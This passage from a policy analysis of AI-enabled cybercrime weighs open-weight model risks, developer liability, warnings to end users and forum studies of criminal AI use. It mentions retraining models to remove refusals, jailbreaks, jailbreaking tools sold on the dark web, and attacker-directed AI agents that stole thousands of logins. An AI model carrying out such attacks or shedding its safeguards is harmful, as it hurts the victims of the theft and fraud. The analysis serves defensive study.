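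The cut lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5 to 81 percent, doubling its failures. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent. Without the cut, the new training would have added about 57 points, and the cut removed fewer than 10 of them, probably because exploiting a flaw is mostly ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well.

By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. A criminal who wants the best free hacking model can choose that one, so cuts like Moonshot's will do little until the other leading developers make them too. Such cuts also do nothing about romance scams or fake passports, which need no hacking. They also hinder security testers, who use the same skills to find flaws before criminals do.

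### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, stored in files. The developer can delete the original page, but not the copies that others have downloaded. Those copies run without connecting to the developer's servers, so any filters there do not apply to them.

The refusals trained into a model remain when its files are copied, but further training can remove them. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that people who make child abuse images retrain open models to do this. An offline model also never receives updates, so a jailbreak that works on it today will always work.

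Computing power limits this freedom. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill almost three terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Anyone who wants to run it must rent several expensive machines or pay a company that hosts it, and a court may be able to reach the supplier in either case. Small models run on home computers, but forum users told one another that offline models were slower and generally much less useful.

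GPT-J-6B, which a volunteer research group released in 2021, has about six billion parameters and fits on an ordinary gaming computer. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), sellers of products including WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, claimed to use GPT-J-6B. The study searched three underground forums for the names of open-weight models without safety limits and, among 16,106 listings, found 32 that concerned such models. Twenty promoted an application, and in the others skilled users explained how to set up a model at home. People who follow those instructions don't need a seller, so police have no operator to arrest or account to close.

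### Should developers pay for misuse?

Developer liability would require a developer to compensate victims or pay a penalty when somebody used its model to commit a crime. Strict liability would apply however careful the developer had been, while a negligence rule would apply only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

Supporters of developer liability can argue that victims now bear most of the harm from misuse while developers collect subscription fees. A developer that had to pay for that harm would spend more on safeguards, and safeguards seem to work at least partly. Hughes and colleagues found a forum seller in 2023 who charged $1 for each fake nude, or $75 for 90. They take that market as a sign that most people could not easily make such images themselves. Early in 2026, any untrained user could make them with xAI's Grok. The researchers want serious regulation of companies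 that release potentially harmful products to the public with little or no safety testing. Developers are also easier to find than the operators in the earlier cases.

Opponents of developer liability can answer that the developer did not choose the victim, and that courts generally hesitate to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. It is also hard to prove which model produced a text or picture. Liability could discourage companies from reporting misuse, because each threat report they now publish voluntarily would become evidence against them. An American court could also make OpenAI pay far more easily than Moonshot, so criminals might move to models whose developers faced no such risk.

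These objections are stronger against strict liability than against negligence. If the developer runs the model itself, a court could examine whether and how quickly it acted on reports of abuse. With an open-weight model, every useful precaution comes before release, so the court would have to decide what misuse the developer should have foreseen from people it could not monitor. The argument for liability would lose its main support if prices for services such as fake nudes stayed flat after developers tightened their safeguards.

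### End users: too many to arrest, cheap to warn

End users are the easiest target in law, because the police force where the customer lives can usually act without extradition.

End users are hard to prosecute because there are so many of them. In April 2026, for example, police warned 75,000 booter users. But many customers may not need prosecuting. On the forum Dread, the 91 percent of accounts active in only one or two stages of fraud wrote a median of two posts or comments, and the typical account was active for less than a day. Some of these people surely returned under other names, but warning letters could do some good where so many users are dabblers.

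If one recipient in twenty stopped buying, the April mailing would have removed 3,750 customers. No court could deal with that many people for the cost of a mailing. The effect on attacks could still be small, because a few heavy customers may order most of them, and those customers seem the least likely to be deterred by an email.

Police could test this by warning a random half of the people on the next customer list they seize, then counting how many from each half appear in the records of the next booter shut down. If the numbers were the same, the warnings would have had no measurable effect.

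A list of end users normally comes from an operator's own records, as it did with LabHost. Targeting end users therefore usually means investigating an operator first, though not necessarily arresting one. People who run a model at home don't appear in any operator's records.

### What criminals use AI for

AI would change this comparison if criminals stopped buying services and used a general model instead. In the largest study of this question, Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of cybercrime forums for words such as "Claude" and "GPT". They found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the search to July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 from the new period.

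The researchers used an AI model to help pick the threads. About four-fifths of its picks were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category, so the researchers relied on their own reading.

Researchers found an active trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots. Interest in "dark AI", chatbots sold to criminals as having no limits, faded after early 2024. People who said they had built one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Skilled programmers saved time with AI, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than from AI.

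The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, to run a criminal business. Nobody was selling agents to set up servers, run booters or manage hijacked computers. In 2026 many forum users took up Claude, but mostly for ordinary programming, and beginners still complained that they could not get useful results.

Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched their Dread posts for 32 AI-related expressions, which appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 percent of the total. The monthly rate rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.4 to 29.1. The hacking community accounted for 62 percent of the mentions. The two fake-document communities had 30 mentions between them, the bank fraud community had three, and the laundering community had five. Criminals can use AI without mentioning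 it, so these figures are better evidence of where people discuss AI than of how many use it.

Security companies describe a busier market. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon about a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. Security firms have a commercial interest in reporting a surge, but such tools are certainly for sale. Rapid7 (2026) lists jailbreaking tools, Telegram bots, prompt packs, open-weight models set up by someone else, and stolen accounts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to buyers who then had to ask one another how to use it.

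Most items on Rapid7's list are crime services that someone sells. These sellers do what Microsoft accuses Storm-2139 of doing, and a prosecutor could treat them as operators or resellers.

### When an agent does the work

The cases developers describe look different from what appears on the forums. Anthropic warned in August 2025 that AI models were carrying out sophisticated attacks as well as advising on them. A year later it reported that single individuals were attacking many victims at once, work that until recently would have taken a team of specialists. Anyone can now download a free framework that links the steps of an attack.

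Google investigated a similar case in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the suspect broke into an organisation's cloud system and built a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours and fixed their own errors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a growing shift from simple prompts to groups of agents that work by themselves.

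These accounts are consistent with the forum studies. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, while Hughes and colleagues read forums that anyone can join. The forums show what most people in the trade do, though more of them may later do what the developers' cases describe.

In an attack like the one Google investigated, no operator sells a service, and the defendant is the person who points the agents at a company's server. He commits the intrusion himself, so a prosecutor does not have to prove what a seller knew about his customers. Booter operators' defence that their services are for testing would hardly help him. But his arrest removes only one attacker, and his computer holds no list of customers for the police to warn.

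Agents most threaten crime services that sell only skill, such as writing malware or translating phishing emails. Other services depend on more than skill. Booters need strangers' badly configured machines or hijacked computers, number-rental services need SIM cards, and a phone network needs its customers' trust. An agent can help someone acquire these things but cannot generate them as text, so criminals who lack them will probably keep buying from somebody who has them.

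Where agents do replace a service, the developer becomes the more useful target, as long as the criminal depends on a model the developer runs. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models in the cases it reported in September 2026, and says those models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Criminals may also have had less access to the models, or hidden their use better, which would help explain the finding. If open-weight models that fit on a home computer become good enough, developers will lose this control over misuse, and police will have only individual attackers to pursue.

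A shift of this kind should show up first in prices. Sellers of phishing kits and booter subscriptions would have to charge less, or would complain that customers now did the job themselves. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users report falling prices for software work in the first half of 2026, which may be an early sign, but they found no collapse in the older crime services.

AI can also help people become operators. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report, a French speaker known only by aliases, used AI while building an online shop for stolen payment cards. The shop had an interactive map of the victims' addresses, and its web address imitated that of the French national police. Customers reached it through Telegram.
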